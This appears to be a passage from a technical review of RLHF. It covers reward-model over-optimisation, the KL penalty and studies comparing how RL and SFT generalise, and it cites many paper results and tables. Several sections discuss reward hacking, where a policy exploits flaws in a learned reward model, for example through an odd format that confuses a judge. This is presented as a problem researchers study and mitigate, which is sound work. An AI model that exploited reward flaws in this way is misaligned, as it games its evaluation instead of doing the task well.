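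*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift in the answers. The reward model learns from comparisons of the SFT model's answers. After the first update, the policy's answers come from a slightly different distribution, and the difference grows as training continues. Collecting more comparisons of SFT answers may not fix this, because a reward model that can't match human judgement everywhere will fit the SFT answers as well as it can and may be inaccurate on the answers the policy now writes.

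To measure true quality cheaply, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model and later scored the finished policy. Partway through reinforcement learning, the researchers retrained the smaller reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to write. They also began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the SFT model.

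On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, SFT had a win rate of 17.8 per cent, ordinary PPO 62.9 and the corrected method 73.6. The corrected method needed no new labels, so ordinary PPO had not used much of the information in its preference data, even on familiar prompts.

The reweighting may explain only a small part of this. In a separate single run, just moving the reference point for the KL penalty raised PPO from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7. To reduce noise, the researchers also flattened the weights so heavily that a weight of a million would become about 1.01. Most of the improvement seems to have come from letting the policy move further from the SFT model in stages. Lowering $\beta$ also helped, but less.

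The KL penalty works against over-optimisation because the ideal solution weights each answer by its starting probability. An answer that the SFT model almost never gives therefore needs a much higher reward to become common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible answers. The worst has a starting probability of 0.02 and the others have 0.49 each, but a flaw in the reward model gives the worst answer the highest reward. By the formula above, the worst answer becomes more likely than another answer when its reward is higher by more than $\beta \log(0.49/0.02)$, or about $3.2\beta$. This threshold is 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but only 0.16 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

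The penalty therefore delays the problem without making the reward model more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for this reason. The penalty also discourages rare answers, whether they are excellent or bad. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but that this is riskier with a learned reward model.

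One proposed way to limit exploits of the reward model is to steer the policy towards regions where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. The idea is that exploits, such as an odd format that happens to confuse a judge, tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. In the proposal's experiments, this method gave better results than a KL penalty. The mathematical argument for it makes assumptions that don't hold for text, and it doesn't rule out a reward model that is wrong over a broad region.

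Another approach adds an SFT loss to preference training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO can minimise its loss by giving B zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between A and C. The model may therefore give the worst answer half the time, because nobody compared C with anything. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer resolves this ambiguity, since that loss is lowest when A has all the probability. A model trained with ordinary SFT can copy bad examples, but there is no reward model to exploit, so it avoids this particular way of drifting towards answers that nobody has assessed.

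### What the 2026 bounds assume and show

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive a limit on how misleading a policy's measured performance can be. They assume a true reward between 0 and 1 and a reward model with some average error on its training data. They measure performance as the learned reward minus a KL penalty, using $n$ prompts with $K$ sampled answers each. They allow for the common practice of clipping, which caps extreme values of the log probability ratio in that penalty at a threshold $\tau$.

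With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between this measured score and the true one is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + C\varepsilon + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell - \ell^\tau|.$$

The first term comes from testing a limited number of prompts and answers, and shrinks as $n$ grows. The middle term comes from reward shift, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution and $C$ is a coverage factor. $C$ equals 1 when the policy's prompts and answers match that distribution, and grows as they diverge from it. The last term comes from clipping the log ratio $\ell$ to $\ell^\tau$.

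Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers, which correspond to the two failures of reward models. Suppose half the prompts in use are about medicine, but only 10 per cent of those in the preference data were. The prompt factor is then about 1.7, so a reward error of 0.1 could grow to 0.17. If only 1 per cent were medical, the factor is about 5 and the error could reach 0.5. Similarly, if training raises the probability of the bad answer in the three-answer example from 0.02 to 0.5 and splits the rest evenly, the answer factor is at least 3.6. Because the factors multiply, a policy that has drifted far from the SFT model has less protection against unfamiliar prompts.

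The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. It requires the preference data to include, even if only rarely, every kind of prompt and answer that the policy will meet. If the data contains no medical prompts and the policy meets one, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is arguably a shift of that kind.

The theory's bound covers how reliably a reward model evaluates a policy in new conditions. The $n$ test prompts come from the same source as the deployment prompts, and only the preference data may come from elsewhere. The bound therefore doesn't show how well a policy trained on one kind of prompt will answer another, and its "generalisation error" isn't the drop from ID to OOD scores. The theory also doesn't compare RLHF with SFT.

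## Does reinforcement learning carry over to other kinds of task?

Summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles are the same task. A bigger change is to train a model on one task and test it on another, such as training on mathematics and testing on conversation. In most such experiments, reinforcement learning has produced higher scores than SFT on the new task. But most of these experiments used RLVR rather than RLHF, and some of the SFT models were so weak that almost any other method would have compared well with them.

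### How far evidence about RLVR applies to RLHF

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write RLHF and RLVR as one objective with different rewards. Leaving out the KL penalty, both maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, y)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score in RLHF and the result of an automatic check in RLVR. The sampling and the updates are the same in both. If these shared steps make reinforcement learning generalise better, the advantage should appear in RLVR experiments, and RLHF should benefit too.

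If the advantage comes from the reward, RLHF may not share it. An automatic check stays accurate however far the model drifts from its starting point, but a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers. For this reason, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists less reward hacking as one of the benefits of RLVR. Models trained with RLVR also usually write out long reasoning before they answer, which could help on new problems whatever the reward.

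### New rules for a card game and for navigation

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks that each had a text version and a picture version.

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these cards. The prompt states the rule each time.

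Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the old rule the king is 10, and a correct answer is

$$10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24.$$

Under the new rule the king is 13, so the same formula gives 33. A correct answer is now

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24.$$

A model can find the second equation if it reads the rule and does the arithmetic, but not if it has only memorised "a king is 10".

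In the navigation task, the model moves along city streets by following written directions such as "turn right to face northwest". During training, it gives each turn as a compass direction. In the out-of-distribution test, it must choose from left, right, slightly left and slightly right.

The researchers also changed the pictures but kept the rules the same. They trained models on black card suits and tested them on red ones. They also trained models on routes in New York and tested them on routes in nine cities around the world.

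Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT on correct answers or PPO, using equal amounts of computation. In PPO, a program checked each answer, and after a mistake the model could try again, up to five times in the card game. A correct equation earned 5 points and a wrong one lost between 1 and 3.

These are the OOD scores, in per cent:

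| Task | What changed | Starting model | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, pictures | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Names of turns | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | Names of turns | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, pictures | Colour of suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, pictures | Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

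PPO improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. This strongly supports the claim that reinforcement learning scores higher on new inputs, at least for these tasks. Chu and colleagues published the in-distribution results only as curves, without exact values, so the generalisation gaps cannot be calculated. They single out the picture version of the card game as the case where SFT could not match PPO even under the training rule. None of their SFT runs on that version kept improving beyond a 30 per cent success rate. If the two methods scored similarly under the training rules on the other tasks, SFT lost far more when the rules changed.

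PPO's improvement was small, though, and it still failed on about 85 per cent of hands with the new card values. The improvement also depended on having several attempts. In the text version, PPO added 6 points to the OOD score when the researchers allowed ten attempts, but only 0.5 points when they allowed one. Some of what carried over may therefore be practice at correcting a failed answer. However, SFT's OOD score still fell when the researchers gave it examples that included errors and feedback.

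On navigation, SFT reduced the share of individual steps the model got right from 80.8% to 1.3%. This is less alarming than it looks, because a model can identify the right direction but use the wrong word for the turn, and the score doesn't separate this from choosing the wrong direction. In one printed failure, the directions were to turn right to face northwest and the prompt allowed only left and right turns, but the model answered "northwest". SFT had still clearly damaged the ability to follow the new instruction, since the starting model mostly managed it.

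In the paper's sample OOD prompts for the card game, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but the answer-format instructions a few lines later still give their value as 10. If the real prompts contained this contradiction, a model that used 10 was following part of its instructions, and the test probably exaggerated SFT's failure.

The test on new cities has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3 completed routes for the starting model, 2 after more SFT and 14 after PPO. PPO's lead is too large to dismiss, but SFT's apparent decline is only one route, which is small enough to dismiss.

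Reinforcement learning also needed SFT here. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the original Llama model in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer. PPO also could not restore performance on the new turns in a navigation model that had already had far too much SFT. A moderate amount of SFT followed by reinforcement learning generalised well.

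### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models only on mathematics and tested them on quite different tasks. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used about 47,000 problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long written "thinking" before the answer and another on solutions without it. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on the same problems and rewarded correct final answers.

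They divided the other tests into two groups. "Other reasoning" covers programming, science, planning and medical questions. "Non-reasoning" covers questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting invented facts and common sense about time. To measure transfer to a group of $n$ tests, they first averaged the relative gains:

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1\right),$$

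where $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the scores on test $i$ before and after training. The transferability index compares this with $G_{\text{math}}$, the same average for the mathematics tests:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{G}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

A positive index means the model improved on the other tests as well as on mathematics, and a negative one means it got worse on them.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning |
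|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | | |
| SFT with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 68.6 | −41.2 |
| SFT without thinking | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 | 741.5 | −250.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 79.6 | 29.3 |

(The paper gives an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The average scores favour reinforcement learning in every group, but the index is less reliable. The SFT model without thinking has an index of 741.5 mainly because it improved so little at mathematics, and that small gain is the denominator. Low starting scores also distort the index. The base model got 10.7 per cent on a multiple-choice planning test, while all three trained models got more than 65, and this sixfold rise outweighs the other results in the group. Recalculating the index for other reasoning from the published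 scores gives about 86 for SFT with thinking and 84 for reinforcement learning, so by this measure SFT with thinking transferred just as well.

On the non-reasoning tests, most of the positive index for reinforcement learning comes from one test, answering questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index falls from 29.3 to under 5. The instruction-following score barely changed, from 69.2 before training to 70.0 after. Reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly preserved these abilities rather than improving them. The programming results are better evidence of a new skill, because reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 while both kinds of SFT lowered it.

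SFT's large losses may not all be lost ability. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished version of Qwen3-14B, which a user can run with thinking on or off. Turning thinking on lowered its score from 90.5 to 42.9 on instruction following and from 70.7 to 5.5 on spotting invented facts. Both modes use the same parameters, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. Probably either the scorer could not handle the written thinking or the thinking broke the required format. The SFT model with thinking scored 42.3 and 2.3, close to the finished model's scores with thinking on.

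This explanation fits the other SFT model less well, since it was trained on solutions without thinking and scored 41.4 and 3.3. Some of the failures would also bother a real user. One prompt asked the model to repeat the request word for word before writing a resignation email. The SFT model produced thousands of repetitive tokens about how to follow the instructions, while the reinforcement learning model copied the request and wrote the email.

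Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that other teams had released. All nine SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tests, and five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models, whose lower starting scores left less room for a drop. For example, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B scored 47.7 on instruction following, and the reinforcement learning model SimpleRL-7B scored 48.4. OpenThinker2-7B's score counts as a large drop because its starting model scored 80.0, while SimpleRL-7B's counts as a slight improvement because its starting model scored 47.4.

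A fairer comparison in the same list is between two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same large set of mixed questions. The SFT model scored 31.7 on instruction following, and the reinforcement learning model scored 72.0. Within mathematics, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that performance on four benchmarks outside the training task improved after the reinforcement learning stage but not after SFT.

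### A direct test of a learned reward

None of these experiments used a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did use one in *Where and What to Reward?*, and they varied the prompts and the reward separately. They applied PPO to Qwen3-4B-Base with no prior SFT and no KL penalty, using 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, general questions from the web, or chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score from a reward model that was not given the correct answer. For comparison, they trained two SFT models on 5,000 examples each.

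| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 62.2 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SFT on chat | 46.2 | 64.6 | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| RLHF on mathematics | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| RLHF on chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

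The chat scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and the rest are accuracies.

The two reinforcement learning runs on mathematics offer the most useful comparison for judging whether RLVR evidence applies to RLHF, because they used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. Their scores on MATH500 and HumanEval are within 2 points of each other, no more than the difference Yin and colleagues found on these tests when they repeated another run with a different random seed. So on tasks with checkable answers, a good reward model can produce much the same transfer as an answer check.

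RLHF on chat did about as well on mathematics as training on mathematics, even though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The programming result is a little less surprising, because 24 per cent of the prompts were about technology and computing.

Transfer was weaker in the other direction, from mathematics to chat. The model trained with RLVR on mathematics scored 29.9 on chat, far above the base model but less than half the score of the model trained with RLHF on chat. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave both models lower scores but ranked them in the same order (8.9 against 21.9). Training on web questions instead of mathematics raised RLVR's chat score only to 35.1. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise found that models trained mainly on mathematics, some with SFT and some with RLVR, trailed their own chat-trained models by 10 to 25 points on conversation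 and creative writing. Experiments with RLVR therefore provide little evidence of how well RLHF handles unfamiliar conversations.

The results also depend on the starting model. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with RLHF on chat, its chat score rose from 20.8 to 35.1, but its MATH500 score rose only from 43.6 to 47.2 and its HumanEval score from 54.9 to 56.7. Unlike Qwen3-4B-Base, the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned. Much of Qwen's large improvement may come from getting a raw pretrained model to use abilities it already had.

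### Why SFT's losses are hard to interpret

Among models trained on chat, the RLHF model scored 33 points higher than the SFT model on MATH500 and nearly 18 points higher on HumanEval. These margins probably overstate the difference between the methods. The SFT models trained on chat and on mathematics both got worse at their own training task, which makes them a poor test of whether SFT generalises. SFT on chat lowered the chat score from 4.3 to 2.6, and SFT on mathematics lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 65.8.

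The comparison changed the data as well as the method. Other language models wrote the SFT data, which came from different collections than the reinforcement learning prompts. The SFT models made three passes over only 5,000 examples, while PPO trained on about 61,000 freshly written answers. Researchers who improved the SFT data or trained for longer have found much better transfer.

Formatting may explain some of the losses here too. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, yet the model given SFT on mathematics scored 10.1. Many of its answers must have lacked a choice that the scorer could read. The same model scored 14.8 per cent on AIME, a harder set of competition problems, nearly double the base model's 7.7 and higher than any of the eight reinforcement learning runs in the main comparison. SFT probably taught the model to write long solutions that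 sometimes never reached a properly formatted answer, since it is unlikely to have made the model better at hard mathematics and worse at easier mathematics. Yin and colleagues analysed errors on MATH500, but only for the base model and the reinforcement learning models.

That analysis suggests that RLHF's improvement on MATH500 is mostly genuine. Only 1.8 per cent of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, and RLHF on chat cut reasoning errors from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent, though this category also includes answers that broke down into repetition. The programming scores are harder to interpret. After one pass over the chat prompts, RLHF's HumanEval score was only 20.1, which Yin and colleagues attribute mostly to the model still learning the response format. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9 before training, well below the 4B model's 58.5, so the base scores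 on this test may also reflect formatting as much as programming ability.

### What the reward model already knew

The policy trained on 5,000 prompts, but its reward model had been trained on 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Language models labelled or filtered most of these pairs, guided by a smaller set of human judgements. The annotators checked facts with search engines and had programs run to see whether they worked. The reward model does well on benchmarks that test whether it can identify the objectively correct answer.

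The policy's chat training therefore didn't include mathematics or programming, but the reward model's training probably did. When the reward model scored mathematics answers, it may have worked almost as a check for correctness, which would explain why the two rewards gave such similar results. When it scored chat answers, it could have favoured careful reasoning in general. A reward model trained only on preferences between Reddit summaries would have helped much less. Yin and colleagues also got similar results with two smaller reward models, but these were trained on the same preference data, so the test doesn't show whether the results depend on that data.

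SFT had no comparable source of information. A fairer test would use the same reward model to select the SFT examples, for instance by best-of-N sampling from the base model, so that both methods benefit from the 26 million pairs.

### RLHF after SFT on the same kind of data

Bhaskar and colleagues provide a second test of a learned reward, using the more usual order of SFT and then RLHF. Their main interest was in training models to think before answering chat prompts, but they also trained ordinary RLHF models as a control. For these, they fine-tuned four models on about 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then applied GRPO with a reward model on 7,500 real user requests. RLHF raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 15 to 25 points over SFT. The effects on other abilities were smaller and less consistent:

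| Starting model | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux), SFT → RLHF | Obscure facts (PopQA), SFT → RLHF | Precise instructions (IFBench), SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 61.2 | 26.4 → 24.5 | 15.6 → 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 → 72.8 | 21.1 → 24.4 | 19.0 → 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.8 → 71.7 | 31.1 → 31.8 | 23.5 → 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.2 → 73.1 | 21.1 → 21.9 | 19.0 → 17.0 |

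RLHF scored higher than SFT on general knowledge in all four cases, but for the two instruction-tuned models it mostly recovered what SFT had lost. These models had scored 70.0 and 75.4 before SFT, and after RLHF one was slightly above its original score and the other slightly below. On precise instructions, RLHF took both models further below their original scores of 23.8 and 28.2. RLHF's lead over SFT was also much larger on chat, the task it had trained on, than on any of these tests. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would not expect this pattern if RLHF's advantage grew as the task became less familiar.

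## Is the difference due to the method or to the training data?

When reinforcement learning beats SFT on new inputs, the reason may be the data rather than the method. SFT models have often trained on a single answer to each prompt, while reinforcement learning sampled eight or more. The SFT prompts also described the task in the same words every time. The SFT answers came from people or from another model, and researchers had little evidence about how long to train on them. If SFT catches up once researchers fix these problems, much of the evidence for reinforcement learning shows only that the SFT datasets were poor.

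Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 fix one or more of these problems. They all use RLVR, not RLHF, so they test the objection only on tasks with checkable answers.

### Instructions that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game in which Chu and colleagues had found that SFT failed when the card values changed. They also trained both models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them.

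In the Sokoban training data, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the grid was always 6×6 with one box. Some tests renamed the commands, for example using 1 for "up". Others used a 10×10 grid, two boxes, or both. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 during training. The tests gave them other values, used numbers from 14 to 19, or added a fifth card.

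SFT on bare answers failed much as before. Qwen solved 98 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands and none with renamed ones. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" test, in which the prompt gave new commands but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 93 per cent on it. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the commands in the prompt, which had never changed in training. Llama behaved the same way in the card game. It scored 71 per cent under the training rule, 0 when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68 per cent on the fake test.

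The sample prompts in the original card experiment gave the new card values in one place and the old ones in another. Lin and colleagues used a prompt template that inserts the current rule in both places, and SFT on bare answers still failed, so the contradiction cannot be the main explanation for SFT's failure.

They then tried two changes to the SFT data. The first varied the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt, and the card examples used several rules, such as counting all face cards as 8. The second added worked reasoning before each answer. The table gives Qwen's success rates in per cent. The reinforcement learning model was trained briefly with SFT on worked reasoning and then with GRPO.

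| Training | Cards, training rule | Cards, face cards = 7 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, letters as commands | Sokoban, large grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 61 | 25 | 6 | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 78 | 70 | 7 | 91 | 92 | 9 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| SFT, both changes | 96 | 93 | 89 | 100 | 97 | 40 |
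| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 87 | 80 | 90 | 76 | 10 |

Varied instructions were enough to make the model respond to the commands, but it took worked reasoning to teach it to calculate with face cards worth more than 10. With both changes, SFT beat reinforcement learning on every test in the table. The only exception in the whole experiment was the five-card game, where Llama scored 37 per cent after reinforcement learning and 23 per cent after the best SFT.

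In these results, whether reinforcement learning's advantage grows with the shift depends on the SFT dataset. The same reinforcement learning model leads SFT on bare answers by 32 points under the training card rule and by 74 points when face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. It trails SFT with both changes by 3 points under the first rule and by 9 points under the second.

The comparison is not entirely fair to reinforcement learning, though, because that model trained on fixed instructions throughout and might also have benefited from varied ones. When both methods had fixed instructions, SFT on worked reasoning scored 73, 80 and 22 per cent on the three sets of renamed Sokoban commands, and reinforcement learning scored 76, 69 and 55. Reinforcement learning started from 90 per cent and SFT from 100, and reinforcement learning lost less on average.

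The Sokoban reward gave full credit only for the move that a search program had chosen, which makes it closer to imitation than most reinforcement learning. Llama's run reached only 43 per cent on the training version of Sokoban, so it was a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint partly by its out-of-distribution scores.

Penalising SFT for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values also raised scores on renamed commands. The strongest penalty raised Llama's scores on these from 0 to between 48 and 67 per cent, but lowered its score on the usual commands from 92 to 77 per cent. Varying the instructions produced a larger gain on renamed commands with a smaller loss on the usual ones.

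### Too much training or too little?

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, also repeated the card experiment, but tested each model throughout SFT instead of only at the end. OOD accuracy peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for a Llama model and 120 of 800 for a Qwen model. It then declined, even though accuracy under the training rule kept rising and the loss on held-out ID examples kept falling.

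Running PPO after the full course of SFT restored part of the lost accuracy, as Chu and colleagues had found, but never exceeded the accuracy of the best SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning repairs damage from SFT and adds no new ability to handle the changed rule. In their view, the original comparison measured SFT after most of the damage was done.

On Llama, PPO helped only when it started between SFT checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the in-distribution success rate was roughly 40 to 80 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that PPO learns from the difference between better and worse attempts, so it learns little when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

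This finding weakens the case for reinforcement learning less than it first appears to. The researchers used the OOD test to find the peak, which probably overstates its height. A developer with only ID data would see the loss still falling at checkpoint 140 and keep training. Reinforcement learning recovers some of the lost accuracy without anyone needing to know where the peak was, and Jin and colleagues compare it to standard techniques that limit overfitting automatically.

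The researchers also looked for what had changed inside the networks. Each weight matrix can be split into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. Restoring the finished SFT model's earlier strengths made almost no difference, but restoring some of its earlier directions recovered OOD accuracy, clearly in Llama and less clearly in Qwen.

The early dip and later recovery that Ren and colleagues found in OOD scores is a different pattern. The table shows it for Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. The figures are averages over three training runs, except in the first row:

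| Passes over the data | MATH500 (ID) | Programming | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one pass through the training data, the instruction-following score was still 6 points below where it started, and with a learning rate five times lower it was only 40.5. Ren and colleagues suggest that brief training explains some of the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues reported.

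Judging by the last column, things probably went wrong early on because the model first learned to write at great length, and many of its answers hit the limit of about 33,000 tokens before reaching a conclusion. Later it learned to check its work and stop.

One study found a rise followed by a fall, and the other found the reverse. Differences between the tests explain much of this. In the card game, the OOD test contradicts something in every training example, so the more firmly a model learns that a king counts as 10, the worse it does when a king counts as 13. Mathematics solutions, however, contain nothing that contradicts the science questions.

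The training examples differ too. The card answers are short, and Jin and colleagues found that the model had learned their format by checkpoint 50, which accounts for some of the early rise. Long reasoning takes much longer to learn. Qwen3-14B-Base could also answer many science questions before training, so training could lower its accuracy on them.

The two curves may also be parts of a single longer curve. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, OOD scores eventually fell again, and so did the mathematics scores.

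Longer training also needs a capable model and good answers. With the same data and schedule, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 14.3 to 9.4 on science and never recovered. The 14-billion version did badly on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same mathematics problems, ending at 38.4 on science and 52.8 on instruction following. But it improved on most of the reasoning tests after training on nothing but worked reasoning about a toy arithmetic game, going from 41.8 to 53.0 on science and from 37.5 to 43.8 on programming. What carried over seems to be a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and backing up, rather than mathematical knowledge. (Training on long reasoning also made the models answer more harmful requests.)

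Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on programming (55.1 against 44.0 for the better GRPO run) and science (63.3 against 51.2), and the two methods were about even on instruction following. SFT had an advantage in training data, because the SFT model imitated a model more than twice its size while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts. The researchers did not match total computation either, and they warn against reading the result as a general ranking of the methods.

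### How many answers, and whose?

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data most carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve OOD benchmarks covering science, planning, everyday reasoning and other subjects. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

The answers used for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a larger "teacher" model, and from the model that GRPO had just produced. At first, only one correct answer per problem was kept. SFT on the GRPO model's answers then averaged 51.3 on mathematics, close to GRPO's own 50.9, but only 38.7 on the OOD tests. Reinforcement learning scored higher on the OOD tests and, since the ID scores were almost equal, also lost less performance between the ID and OOD tests.

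GRPO sampled eight answers per problem, about 138,000 in all, of which 39,623 were correct. The researchers therefore built SFT datasets with the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each problem as in GRPO's samples.

| Training | Answers | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| GRPO | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on teacher's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on GRPO model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
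| SFT on 70% GRPO model, 30% teacher | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on teacher's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on GRPO model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% GRPO model, 10% teacher | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Matching the number of answers closed the gap, and SFT on the 90/10 mix scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO. We would expect a difference of about that size from chance, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained each model only once. It is therefore safer to conclude that SFT matched GRPO. The scores were also close on Qwen3-8B-Base, at 42.6 for the best mix and 42.5 for GRPO.

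About 71 per cent of the answers in the large datasets reach a wrong final result. It's surprising that adding these answers helped, because SFT can only train a model to imitate them, whereas GRPO can lower their probability. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the reasoning in samples of the wrong answers, and the graders rated 82 and 91 per cent of it as correct or mostly correct. A model can still learn a lot from an answer that goes wrong only at the end. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7).

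More computation alone does not explain the improvement. Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers used nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set, but produced lower OOD scores. This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Ren and colleagues, in which repeating a small set of examples beat a single pass over a large one. The results may differ because long reasoning from a much stronger model is hard to learn and needs repetition, while the GRPO model's answers are close to what Qwen2.5-7B would generate anyway, so variety matters more.

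Some of the gap that the extra data closed may have come from how answers were formatted. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10 per cent. The model trained by SFT on one teacher answer per problem scored 1.1 per cent, which suggests that the scorer could not find a choice in most of its answers. The starting model scored 9.2 per cent, and GRPO raised that to 45.7. Ren and colleagues got 34.8 per cent from what appears to be the same starting model on the same test with different prompts and scoring, so a good deal of GRPO's 36-point gain probably came from better formatting too.

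If MMLU-Pro and a variant of it are excluded, SFT with one answer per problem almost catches up with GRPO, provided that the answers come from the right sources. On the other ten tests, GRPO averages 44.7 and SFT on the small 70/30 mix averages 44.5.

### Rare solution methods

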